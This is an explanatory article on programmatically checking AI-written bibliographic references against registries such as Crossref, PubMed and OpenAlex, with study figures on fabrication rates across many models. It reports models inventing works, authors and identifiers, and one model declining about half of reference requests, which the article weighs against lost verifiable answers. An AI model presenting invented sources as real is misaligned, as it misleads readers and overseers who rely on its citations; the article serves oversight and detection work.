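# Checking AI Factual Claims Against Authoritative Registries: Bibliographic References as the Model Case

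## What it means to check a claim against a registry

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can produce an invented statement as fluently as a true one, and researchers usually call these inventions hallucinations. Finding them generally takes someone who knows the subject. But a program can check some statements, because they name things that somebody keeps a list of, such as a journal article, a court decision, a software package, or an official unemployment figure. The program can look up the entry and compare it with what the model wrote.

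A registry is a maintained list of records that people treat as the authority on what exists in some domain. The central registry for scholarly work is Crossref, a non-profit organisation to which publishers send the details of what they publish. Each record has fields such as title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference). The claim to check is a reference, meaning the bibliographic entry that a text gives for a source.

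### Identifiers and matching

Checking is easiest when the reference carries an identifier, a string that names exactly one record. Scholarly publishers mostly use the DOI, or digital object identifier. The DOI Foundation describes it in *The Identifier* as a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. In 10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.62, the part before the first slash belongs to the publisher, the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the rest identifies one work. Resolving a DOI means looking it up and retrieving the record it names. A person who enters this one in a browser reaches a web page, while a program can request the same details as structured data. Both routes lead to Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues' *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), which appeared as a preprint and, a year later, on pages 912 to 928 of a conference volume.

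A reference can be wrong even if its DOI resolves. A model can attach a working DOI to the wrong title or author names, so the program still has to compare the reference's fields with the registry record.

Many references have no identifier. The program must then search the registry by title and other details and decide whether any candidate is the work in question, which is harder to automate than it looks. This task is known as entity resolution. Crossref calls it matching and compares it to a reader pasting a citation into a search engine, skimming the results, opening the promising ones and checking their details against the citation.

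### Existence, description, support

A sentence that cites a source raises the questions of whether the source exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether it supports the sentence. If the source exists, a registry lookup can usually confirm that. The lookup can also establish whether the reference is correct, as far as the registry's own fields are accurate. It cannot establish whether the source supports the sentence, because a registry record holds the work's title and authors but seldom anything about whether its findings support a particular claim.

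A citation can match its registry record even when the claim it accompanies is false. In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code from plain-language descriptions, on 166 beginners' programming exercises. Copilot solved 79 at the first attempt and another 53 after the researchers reworded or expanded the descriptions. Suppose a model writes that Copilot solves about 80% of such exercises unaided, and cites this paper with the right title, authors and year. Every field would match the record, but the claim would be false, because Copilot solved only 48% without a person revising the description. A checker could find this error only by reading the paper.

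### One reference, field by field

In 2025, someone else's bibliography listed the same paper under other people's names. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), an audit of references in computing-education research led by the Copilot paper's first author, reproduces the entry as printed. The entry cites the Technical Symposium of SIGCSE, a computing-education group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

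| Field | Printed reference | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language | The same |
| Authors | Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil, Andrew Petersen | Paul Denny, Viraj Kumar, Nasser Giacaman |
| Year | 2024 | 2023 |
| Venue | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2024 | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2023 |

The entry has no DOI, so a checker has to start with the title. The symposium's programme prints Denny, Kumar and Giacaman's title with a lower-case "using", so a comparison that requires identical characters would miss the paper. If the checker ignores capitalization, the two titles match in full.

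The listed authors do not match the paper's actual authors at all. Denny and colleagues could find no record of the three listed people ever publishing together, and the second name looks like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. The year given, 2024, is weaker evidence of an error than the author list. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and in the proceedings in March 2023, so a careful author could give either year. A checker that allows a one-year difference for such cases might well accept 2024 too.

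The verdict on this reference is a conflict because the program found the record that belongs to the title, but other fields in the reference contradict it. If all the fields had agreed, the verdict would have been a match. If the search had found no record close enough to consider, the verdict would have been "not found". A fourth verdict covers items outside the registry's scope, such as a blog post when the registry lists only journal articles. A failed search for such an item is uninformative.

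The result of a check depends on how many fields the checker chooses to compare. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked only for titles that do not exist, so the Copilot entry would pass their check. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, also count a substantial mismatch in the author list, which would catch the entry, but they deliberately ignore differences in year and venue. The usual terms also blur the difference between a fabricated reference and a metadata error. Strictly, a fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. The Copilot paper exists, so its entry is a metadata error, though an extreme one, but Denny and colleagues still class it as a hallucination. The distinction matters to someone looking for the paper, because they can still find it by its title.

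### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

A failed search may reflect a fault in the search rather than a fabricated reference. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined an audit that had overlooked this. The audit's first version failed to resolve 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models and presented this as a sign of widespread fabrication. None of the 939 references it had classed as phantoms turned out to be fabricated. One fault was in the pattern used to extract DOIs, which captured text beyond the end of valid identifiers, so the program looked up unregistered strings.

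The repeat audit took the bibliographies from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs, and never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. It found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. The first version's 939 flags included none of these 13, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

Program faults are only one reason a reference may go unmatched. When Zhao and colleagues inspected unmatched references by hand, they mostly found non-academic sources and titles that their software had extracted incorrectly. Dealing with those two problems reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%, before they consulted any other database. They still do not call the remainder fabricated, because some references matched nothing long before language models existed. They use that earlier rate as a baseline and attribute only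 the excess to hallucination. This works for estimating the total number of hallucinated references, but an editor cannot use it to determine whether a particular reference is real.

To judge a single reference, a checker needs more than an empty search result. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) requires that the title be untraceable and that the journal, volume, issue and page numbers also fail to lead to the work. One reference in the bibliography with the Copilot entry meets both conditions. It lists an article called "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" on pages 36 to 42 of the 2020 symposium proceedings. Denny and colleagues could not find the title anywhere, and no article in that volume starts on page 36. The page number is the stronger evidence because anyone can check a volume's whole table of contents, while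 no search index covers everything.

### How matching errors become detection errors

Crossref's *How good is your matching* distinguishes two errors a matching program can make, returning the wrong identifier (here called a false match) and returning none when it should have returned one (a missed match). When the program is used to detect fabrications, these errors have the opposite effect, since a false match can make it miss a fabricated reference and a missed match can make it flag a real one.

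In a missed match, the checker fails to link a real reference to its record and wrongly reports an honest author's citation as suspect. In a false match, it links a reference to the record of a different work. A fabricated reference whose title resembles a real paper's can then pass the check and appear to be confirmed by the registry. Requiring closer agreement before accepting a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

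Precision and recall are the standard measures for both matching and flagging, so it must be clear which task they describe. Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* defines precision in matching as the number of correct matches divided by all the matches the program made, and recall as the number of correct matches divided by all those it should have made. A matcher with poor recall therefore causes real references to be flagged, and one with poor precision lets fabricated references pass as real.

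For the flags themselves, the definitions are these:

- precision of flags = fabricated or wrong references flagged ÷ all references flagged
- recall = fabricated or wrong references flagged ÷ all fabricated or wrong references
- false-flag rate = sound references flagged ÷ all sound references

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated or wrong. It flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so its recall is 90% and its false-flag rate is 5%. Only 18 of its 67 flags are right, a precision of 27%, which means that nearly three flags in four fault an author for a sound reference. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would not help in judging the checker, because a program that never flagged anything would score 98% on the same list.

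### Why references became the model case

People who oversee AI systems often face output that they are not qualified to judge. Russinovich and colleagues point out that assessing a technical statement in a scientific paper tends to require an expert, while anyone can check whether a reference leads to a real work with compatible authors. The check is also cheap, costing about four cents a paper when their program scanned one conference's proceedings.

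The person checking also doesn't have to trust the model, because the record comes from the publisher and stays the same however confidently the model wrote. Agrawal and colleagues tried a method that does rely on the model. They asked it several times, in separate sessions, who had written a given title, and compared the answers. The model often gave inconsistent author lists for invented titles. This method is useful where no registry exists, but its evidence comes from the system being checked. Many registry checkers also use a language model to split a reference into its fields, but a person can compare that model's output with the printed entry.

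Agrawal and colleagues proposed invented references as the "model organism" of hallucination research, the counterpart of the fruit fly in biology. Titles are fixed and mostly too specific to turn up on the web by chance, and publishers want people to find them. The researchers had models list works on 200 computer-science topics, then searched the web for each title in quotation marks and labelled it real if anything came back. On a sample of 100 titles, this crude test agreed with each of four human experts at least 99 times. However, the result applies to bare titles in one well-indexed field and is weak evidence of how the test would perform on long bibliographies full of typing errors and obscure reports. The test would also have labelled the Copilot entry real, because it did not check author names.

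Bibliographic references are also well suited to checking because their registries are large and open. Crossref (2026) counted 186,111,312 records on 25 July 2026, and according to its *Metadata Retrieval* page, anyone may reuse them without restriction. OpenAlex (2026), an open index that draws on many sources, reports holding 477 million works. Few other kinds of factual claim can be checked against anything comparable.

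The underlying reason, as Zhao and colleagues put it, is that "a cited reference exists or it does not." That is true of nearly all references, but some are hard to classify. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supposed 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Google Scholar lists the article because a group of researchers keeps citing it, but no database holds the article itself, and the volume and page numbers do not fit the journal. It may have been an internal paper that outsiders cannot obtain. Xu and colleagues count it as a ghost, while Zhao and colleagues, who accept a title if several papers consistently cite it, would probably have accepted it.

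## Writing the output so that a program can check it

Someone setting up a language model can decide in advance what the model must write down for each claim, and that choice largely determines what a program can test afterwards. A checker working through a printed bibliography has only the fields the authors gave.

A model usually needs to be told to give references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put the same questions to ten models with and without a request for references. A strict parser found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers written without the request, though it would have missed a passing mention of an author.

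When a prompt does ask for references, models tend to format them correctly whether or not the works exist. Qian (2026) had four models, all now old, write 17,443 citations from memory in support of 144 claims. At most 47.5% of any model's citations were to works that exist. Asking for works from a particular range of years lowered that share sharply, but the entries stayed well formed. Good formatting lets a program look up a reference, but it isn't evidence that the work exists.

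### What each claim should carry

A checkable claim comes with an identifier for its source, a few fields that describe the source, the exact words the claim rests on, and the place where those words stand. For one claim drawn from Agrawal and colleagues' paper on invented references, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Invented references are common and easy to study | No lookup; a reader compares it with the quotation |
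| DOI | 10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.62 | It resolves to a record |
| Title | Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References? | It agrees with the title in that record |
| Authors | Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey, Kalai | The record has the same surnames in the same order |
| Year | 2024 | It agrees with the record, allowing for a preprint |
| Quotation | "frequent and easy-to-study nature" | The words occur in the source's text |
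| Location | Abstract | They occur in that part of the text |

The program first resolves the DOI and compares the reference's title, authors and year with the record it retrieves. If the titles differ, the program reports a conflict, but a search for the cited title often finds the intended work. If the DOI doesn't resolve, the program runs the same title search before it reports "not found".

The quotation needs a separate test because a bibliographic registry seldom holds the text of a work. The program has to obtain a copy, such as an open-access one, and search it for the quoted words. The output must include an exact quotation because this search can't find a paraphrase. Even an accurate quotation can fail to match because of curly quotation marks or a hyphen at a line break, so the program should standardize these in both texts before searching.

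The location helps a person find the passage, and it can also show whose finding it is. In a section on related work, Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the citations GPT-3.5 wrote in one test were invented. A model could quote that sentence word for word and still credit the finding to Naser. A location field that reads "related work" would at least warn the reader that the finding may come from another study.

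### Why the fields should overlap

The title and authors let a program catch an identifier that resolves to the wrong paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular adipose tissue, but with an orthodontics paper's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Another model gave a correct title on immunotherapy with an economics paper's identifier. Given only the identifier, a program would have retrieved a real record and had nothing to compare it with.

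Which fields a checker should compare depends on the error it is meant to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had models with web search write reference entries and looked at which fields went wrong together. Of the entries with a wrong venue, 98% also had a wrong DOI. They conclude that author, venue and year are enough to reveal that a model has used the wrong record altogether. However, they counted an author field as correct if the first author's surname was right. Topaz and colleagues found that models writing from memory typically get the first author right and invent the others, so a checker meant to catch metadata errors has to compare the whole author list.

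Overlapping fields reveal an error only when they contradict each other, so they miss a citation whose fields all come from the same wrong record. Turner (2026) reports in *Agent Skill* that he made such an error himself. In a passage about agreeing expectations with a collaborator, he cited Vicens and Bourne's 2009 article "Ten Simple Rules To Combine Teaching and Research" when he meant their 2007 article on successful collaboration. The title, authors, year and DOI all matched each other. His checking program detected the error only because it also compares cited papers with the sentences that cite them. If he had needed to supply a quotation, he would probably have noticed the error himself, because he would not have found a suitable sentence in the article on teaching.

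### Four ways to produce the record

A model can write the whole record itself or leave parts of it to a program. The four possible arrangements differ in which errors can still occur.

| Design | Errors that become impossible | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the record from memory and a program checks it | None; the check removes what it detects | Invented works, wrong fields, wrong identifiers |
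| The model searches and copies what it finds | None, because the model still writes every field | The same ones, but fewer |
| The model gives a pointer and a program fills in the fields | References to unregistered works; fields that differ from the registry | A pointer to the wrong work; the registry's own mistakes |
| The program lets the model write only entries that exist | Titles or identifiers that are not on the list | The wrong entry, above all when the right one is missing |

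In all four, the model can still cite a real work that does not support the claim.

### Writing from memory

The fullest test of what models produce unaided is a September 2026 study by Topaz and colleagues. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and removed one reference from each. They had earlier identified 50 of these references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real. They then asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the complete missing reference, including a PubMed number or DOI. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and none had web search.

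This produced 24,518 usable responses. A program without any language model in it searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the researchers inspected every near-match by hand. They sorted the responses into four classes:

- verifiable (30.9%): the title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier resolves to that paper
- partial match (12.0%): the title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it
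- fabricated (55.4%): the title matches no paper in any of the four indexes
- declined (1.7%): the model refused to give a reference

The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral that produced no verifiable references. The rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

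Even a verifiable reference was often wrong in its details. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Models that were equally good at naming real papers could differ widely here:

| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Author list right, share of verifiable | Every field right, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
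| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model got every field right more often than Opus 4.6, at 54.6%. That score doesn't measure whether a reference suited the passage, because Topaz and colleagues only compared each reference with the record of the paper the model had named.

For the 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, the models' answers bore little resemblance to the original fabrications, and identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. When models fabricated a reference, they generally made up a new one, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch few new fabrications.

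Newer models don't always cite more accurately from memory alone. In Naser's audit, the share of citations that matched nothing in three databases rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 11.4%. The true fabrication rates are somewhat lower, because a follow-up check of 75 unmatched citations found that eight were real. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, which fits Qian's result for restricted years.

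### Leaving the reference blank

Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the prompts, with a message that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and every other model declined less than 3%.

Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference for 21.3% of the prompts it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, did so for 13.0%. Per hundred prompts, including those declined, Opus 4.8 produced about three fewer fabrications than Sonnet 4.5 and at least 38 fewer verifiable references. These totals favor Sonnet 4.5, but the comparison may be unfair to Opus 4.8. If a passage's original reference was fabricated, there may be no real paper that fits, and declining is then the right answer. We also don't know what Opus 4.8 would have written for the prompts it declined.

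A record format should allow the value "no source found", because a model that must fill every field has no correct way to answer when it has no source. When the program reads this value, it can delete the claim or print it as unsupported. The fabrication rate should be calculated both over all prompts and over answered prompts only, because a model that never answers would have a rate of zero over all prompts. Whether a model abstains when it should depends partly on how its training rewarded abstention.

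### Whether the newest models still fabricate

Developers have released newer models since Topaz and colleagues ran their tests, and by late November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The main evidence for this optimism comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of those findings was the 55% from 2023 mentioned above, which Walters and Wilder got by prompting ChatGPT for brief literature reviews and looking up each reference.

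Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, though some models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing the best models "at or approaching zero". Queen and Zou make the weaker claim that the finding that models fabricate citations has expired, meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original effect was 55%, so the label alone could still apply if 11% of citations, or about one in nine, were fake. They class invented software package names and hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened, not expired.

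These results and those of Topaz and colleagues can both be right, because the models and the tasks differ. In a literature review, the model chooses the works and can keep to those it can cite accurately. Topaz and colleagues required a reference, with an identifier, for one particular spot in a specialised text. The best current models probably seldom invent works when asked for an ordinary overview. For narrow requests without search, the latest detailed figures are still bad, though they cover only models released up to May 2026.

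Better models will not remove the hallucinated citations already in print. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 of them.

### Searching and copying

A model with web search can look up a work, but it still has to transcribe the details. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this step on 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a title and first author and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a format that reference managers use. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

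Most of the faults were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented the content of 1.8%. The DOI, which matters for checking, was among the least accurate fields, correct in only 75.5% of entries.

Accuracy also fell from 92.7% of fields for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although the models ran a search for nearly all the recent ones. This suggests that they rely on memory even when they have search results. The companies' interfaces do not show whether a model copied a given field from a web page or recalled it, so Rao and Callison-Burch could not confirm this.

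Web addresses can be wrong in the same way. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the URLs in answers from ten models and research agents, all since superseded. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the URLs failed to load. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and counted a URL as hallucinated if it had no archived copy. This was the case for 3% to 13% of all URLs. The test is imperfect because some real pages disappear before anyone archives them. Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest hallucination rate at 13.3%. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of URLs were dead but only 3.5% had no archived copy, which suggests that most of its dead links were to real pages it had found through an outdated index.

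When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing URLs and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell sharply, for example from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The 0.6% figure is doubtful, because the same paper counts 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final URLs as probably invented. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access. A small model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing URLs that had already been flagged. Even a working URL is weaker evidence than a resolved DOI, because it comes with no standard record to compare with the citation.

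### Letting a program supply the fields

If models are poor at transcription, a program can do it instead. The model supplies a pointer, such as a DOI or the number of an entry in a list of search results, and the program prints the authors, title and year straight from the registry. The reference then cannot include an invented co-author unless the registry does. The same method prevents misquotation if the model gives the number of a sentence and the program copies the sentence. For statistics, the model identifies a table cell and the program copies its value.

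Rao and Callison-Burch tried a halfway version, in which a program fetched the registry's entry for each paper and the model then revised its own entry against it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the lookup tool and write the entry in one go, they introduced errors into 4.8%.

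The gain is probably smaller in practice. The program in the two-step version looked up each paper by the URL or DOI in the benchmark's data, whereas a real user would depend on the model to find it. Rao and Callison-Burch also used the same lookup tool to compile part of the answer key.

If the model supplies only an identifier and the program takes every other field from the registry, the program has nothing to compare with the record and can't detect a wrong identifier. If the model with the orthodontics number had supplied nothing else, the program would have printed a flawless reference to an orthodontics paper. To prevent this, the model also writes the title, the program compares it with the record, and only the registry's version goes into the text. Having the model choose from a numbered list of search results also helps, because it then never has to write a long identifier from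 memory.

Restricted decoding goes further by intervening while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before the model picks one, a program can rule out every token that would not lead to an entry on a given list, so the model can produce only entries on that list. Suppose the list holds Vicens and Bourne's two articles and no other title beginning "Ten Simple Rules". After those three words, the model can continue only with "for" or "To", and after "To" the rest of the title is fixed.

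Restricting the model's citations to entries on a list requires control over the decoding process, which companies that offer models over the internet do not always give, and a list that is kept up to date with new publications. More seriously, the model has to choose an entry even if the work it needs is missing. It then cites a real but irrelevant paper with a valid record, so every lookup succeeds, whereas a lookup would have exposed an invented title. The list should therefore include a "no suitable source" entry so that the model can always decline.

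## Choosing a registry and knowing its gaps

No registry lists everything that scholars cite. Anyone setting up a checker has to decide which registries to consult and how much weight to give an empty result from each. Both decisions depend largely on who writes the records. Publishers supply records directly to some registries, librarians and editors curate others, and programs assemble the largest ones by merging whatever records they can collect.

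| Registry | Who writes the records | What it covers best | Access for programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Publishers | Articles, conference papers and book chapters with a Crossref DOI | Free |
| PubMed | Publishers, then indexers at the US National Library of Medicine | Biomedical journals | Free |
| DBLP | Editors at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre | Computer-science conferences and journals | Free |
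| arXiv | The papers' authors | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | Free |
| OpenAlex | A program that merges other sources | Nearly all fields, including repositories | Free data, limited free searches |
| Semantic Scholar | A program that merges other sources | Nearly all fields | Free, with limits |
| Google Scholar | A program that reads the web and papers' bibliographies | The widest range, including obscure items | No official route |

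### Who writes the records

Over 24,000 organisations deposit records with Crossref, according to Crossref's *2026 public data file now available* (2026), and the collection grew by 12.7 million records in a year. Crossref adds some details itself, such as retraction notices. The organisations differ in how much they supply, and Crossref (2026) warns that completeness and quality vary from record to record.

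Crossref and DataCite both register DOIs. DataCite, which mainly serves repositories, registered over 36 million in 2025 and now has more than 100 million (DataCite, 2026). arXiv gets its DOIs from DataCite, so a program that looks up an arXiv DOI only in Crossref will find nothing and may flag a real preprint. The DOI system's central resolver handles DOIs from both organisations.

Crossref's records include more than 1.8 billion references from its members' publications, and over 698 million of them have no DOI, according to *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and colleagues, 2025). A checker has to search by title for these references, which are more than a third of the total, so the registry's breadth matters more.

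PubMed is the obvious choice in medicine. *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) reports 1,334 files in the 2026 release, or about 40 million records at the usual 30,000 per file. A PubMed number that has stopped working may still have belonged to a real paper. Most deleted records are duplicates, and the article stays in PubMed under another number, according to *About Pubservatory*, a page from ZB MED, the German life-sciences library. DBLP is narrower still, but its editors work venue by venue, so it is a good place to check whether a paper appeared at a particular computer-science conference.

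OpenAlex is far larger because it merges records from other sources. Of its 477 million works, it added 192 million from DataCite and repositories when it rewrote its software in late 2025. The rewrite also changed how it classifies works. SUB Göttingen's *Walden*, a university library's comparison of works from 2018 to 2024, reports that records assigned to repositories rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while those assigned to conferences fell by 42%. OpenAlex probably still has the conference papers and may have filed them under another heading, but a checker that searched only conference records would have missed them.

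### What the registries miss

In the largest measurement of coverage, Zhao and colleagues searched a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles of references in 2.5 million papers and found 95.1% of them. About half of the rest were not academic works under their definition, which excluded theses, government and industry reports, news articles, software documentation and datasets. These figures cover only references that give a title. Authors in some fields customarily leave titles out, and Zhao and colleagues set aside 18.2% of their data for this reason.

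Excluding reports and web pages prevents many false flags, but then the checker can't catch an invented government report. For software, a package index is a better authority than any bibliographic registry. Ordinary web pages have no registry.

Among scholarly works, the gaps follow a pattern. Data School searched Crossref, OpenAlex, Google Scholar and Scopus, a commercial index, for references in papers by researchers at Dutch universities. The real works that its program failed to find included:

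- publications from before the internet
- reports and other "grey literature" from outside academic publishing
- works that the author had cited under a translated title
- conference papers that no index listed individually
- book chapters behind paywalls
- articles that the author had listed as "submitted" or "forthcoming"

Non-English work is difficult even for people to check. For a *Nature* investigation, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), reporters examined the 100 publications that a tool from the company Grounded AI had picked out as the most suspicious of about 4,000. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, and in 22 the references were genuine. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

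Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with biomedical papers and excluded references to any venue that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This avoids wrongly flagging authors who cite small journals, but it also exempts fabricated references that name an obscure or invented journal.

### New works and access

A checker that uses an old copy of a registry will also miss recent records. Crossref's live service includes new records as publishers deposit them, but its free bulk file comes out once a year. The 2026 file stops in March with nearly 180 million records, and by late July Crossref had about six million more. A checker that relied on the file would report all of those as "not found". PubMed issues daily updates, and *PubMed 2026 Baseline Release Scheduled* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) shows that PubMed accepts publishers' records before its own indexers have finished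 with them. Preprints usually appear on arXiv within days of submission. If a reference is to a paper from last month, an empty result in any index is only weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

Checking references in bulk can run into usage limits. OpenAlex allows unlimited free lookups by DOI but only 1,000 free searches a day, according to its *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*. That is enough for about 20 papers with 50 references each if none of the references has a DOI. Users without a free key get a tenth of the allowance, according to OpenAlex's *Authentication & Pricing*. Anyone who needs more can download the whole dataset for free and search it locally. Google Scholar doesn't offer a dataset download and blocks automated visitors, so Zhao and colleagues used a third-party service to access it.

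### Errors in the records

When a reference and a record disagree, the record may be the one at fault. Denny and colleagues found many such cases in their audit of computing-education papers. They took 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 and tried to link each one to the metadata of the ACM's digital library, which succeeded for 39,620. A program then picked out 1,278 linked references whose authors seemed not to match. On inspection, 450 of these actually cited something else, such as a blog post with a similar title. Two coders classified the remaining 828 by hand:

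| Finding | References |
|---|---|
| Fault in the ACM's metadata; the printed reference was correct | 229 |
| Error in the printed author list | 225 |
| Valid variant of a real reference | 188 |
| Working-group or task-force report, which authors cite in many forms | 150 |
| Other typing mistake or human error | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The 229 faults were in the ACM's stored copies of the papers' reference lists. For example, the software had dropped an "et al." or split a name at an accented letter, so that "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar", although the PDF was correct. Any checker that takes bibliographies from a publisher's metadata instead of from the papers will have the same faults in its input.

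To look for fabrications, Denny and colleagues took the 225 references with faulty author lists, added 239 that had neither an ACM record nor a title match in Semantic Scholar, and searched for all 464 by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid publication record for it and some of its bibliographic details were verifiably false. Thirty references met both conditions, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen matched no publication. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some invented author names, so strictly speaking they are metadata errors.

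Thirty is a minimum because the audit considered only some of the references without an ACM record, the 904 that appeared to cite computing-education venues. The result also shows that a failed search in one index proves little. Even if all 30 had been among the 239 references that Semantic Scholar could not match, 87% of those failed searches would have had some other cause.

Sometimes a registry has two correct records for one paper. Until 2009 the ACM listed papers from its main computing-education conference both in the proceedings and in a bulletin, with different DOIs and venues. A checker that uses only one of these records will report a conflict when an author cites the other.

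Registries do correct their mistakes. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) mentions about 165,000 corrections from a French ministry's tool, and the repair of a fault that had hidden about three million abstracts from users. Before the repair, a checker that looked for quotations in abstracts would have missed those abstracts.

### How a fabricated reference acquires a record

Registries can also list works that do not exist. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens in Google Scholar:

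1. An author publishes a paper with a fabricated reference in its bibliography.
2. Google Scholar's software reads the bibliography and looks for each cited work among the documents it has indexed.
3. If it finds no such document, it can create a record from the reference alone, with the label "CITATION". The record has no abstract and usually no link.
4. Other papers cite the same title, and the record's citation count grows.
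5. A researcher or a program searches for the title, finds the record or a page that cites it, and concludes that the work is real.

It makes sense for Google Scholar to keep these records because many belong to real works it has not indexed, such as print-only sources. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers cite the title.

Tay traced an article called "Education Governance and Datafication", supposedly by Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written together, but they did not write this article. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes finding the title cited in a manuscript submitted to a journal that Williamson edits. That citation listed Williamson as the only author and named a different journal. By the time Tay looked, the Google Scholar record had 43 citations. The free version of ChatGPT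 said that the paper existed and gave as its source a web page from another journal, which had only cited it.

The reference is probably not older than ChatGPT, though Tay argued that it was, because two of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021. In a comment under Tay's article, a reader who traced 41 of the citing works reported that one was dated 31 December 2023 and the rest were from 2024 or later. The 2019 paper cited a different work, and the "2021" paper's metadata showed that its author had submitted it in 2025.

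The same reader counted at least 30 different versions of the reference, including nine non-existent books from one publisher and four encyclopedia entries with invented DOIs. This variety suggests that language models made up the title many times, since authors who copied from each other's bibliographies would mostly have repeated the same details. Models seldom reproduce a fabricated reference exactly, but they can apparently produce the same obvious title for two well-known names.

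A different case certainly predates ChatGPT. The publisher Elsevier made up a reference to show authors its preferred format, and some of them left it in their own bibliographies. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found more than 500 citations to it in Web of Science, a commercial index. Of 11 recent articles that Harzing could read in full, eight cited it to support an unrelated statement.

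### Which checkers accept these records

According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create records from citations alone, so a checker that uses only those two avoids this problem. A checker that falls back on Google Scholar needs a rule for handling citation-only records.

Zhao and colleagues accept such a record if at least three works cite it, and they accept a title if it appears in at least three Google Scholar entries. The threshold prevents a single paper from confirming its own fabricated reference, but "Education Governance and Datafication" would pass easily. The researchers deliberately chose rules that undercount fabrications, and lowering the threshold to two did not change the overall trend. But they found that citation-only entries have risen steeply since 2024. If that continues, their method will accept more fabricated references each year, and its estimates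 will fall further below the true number.

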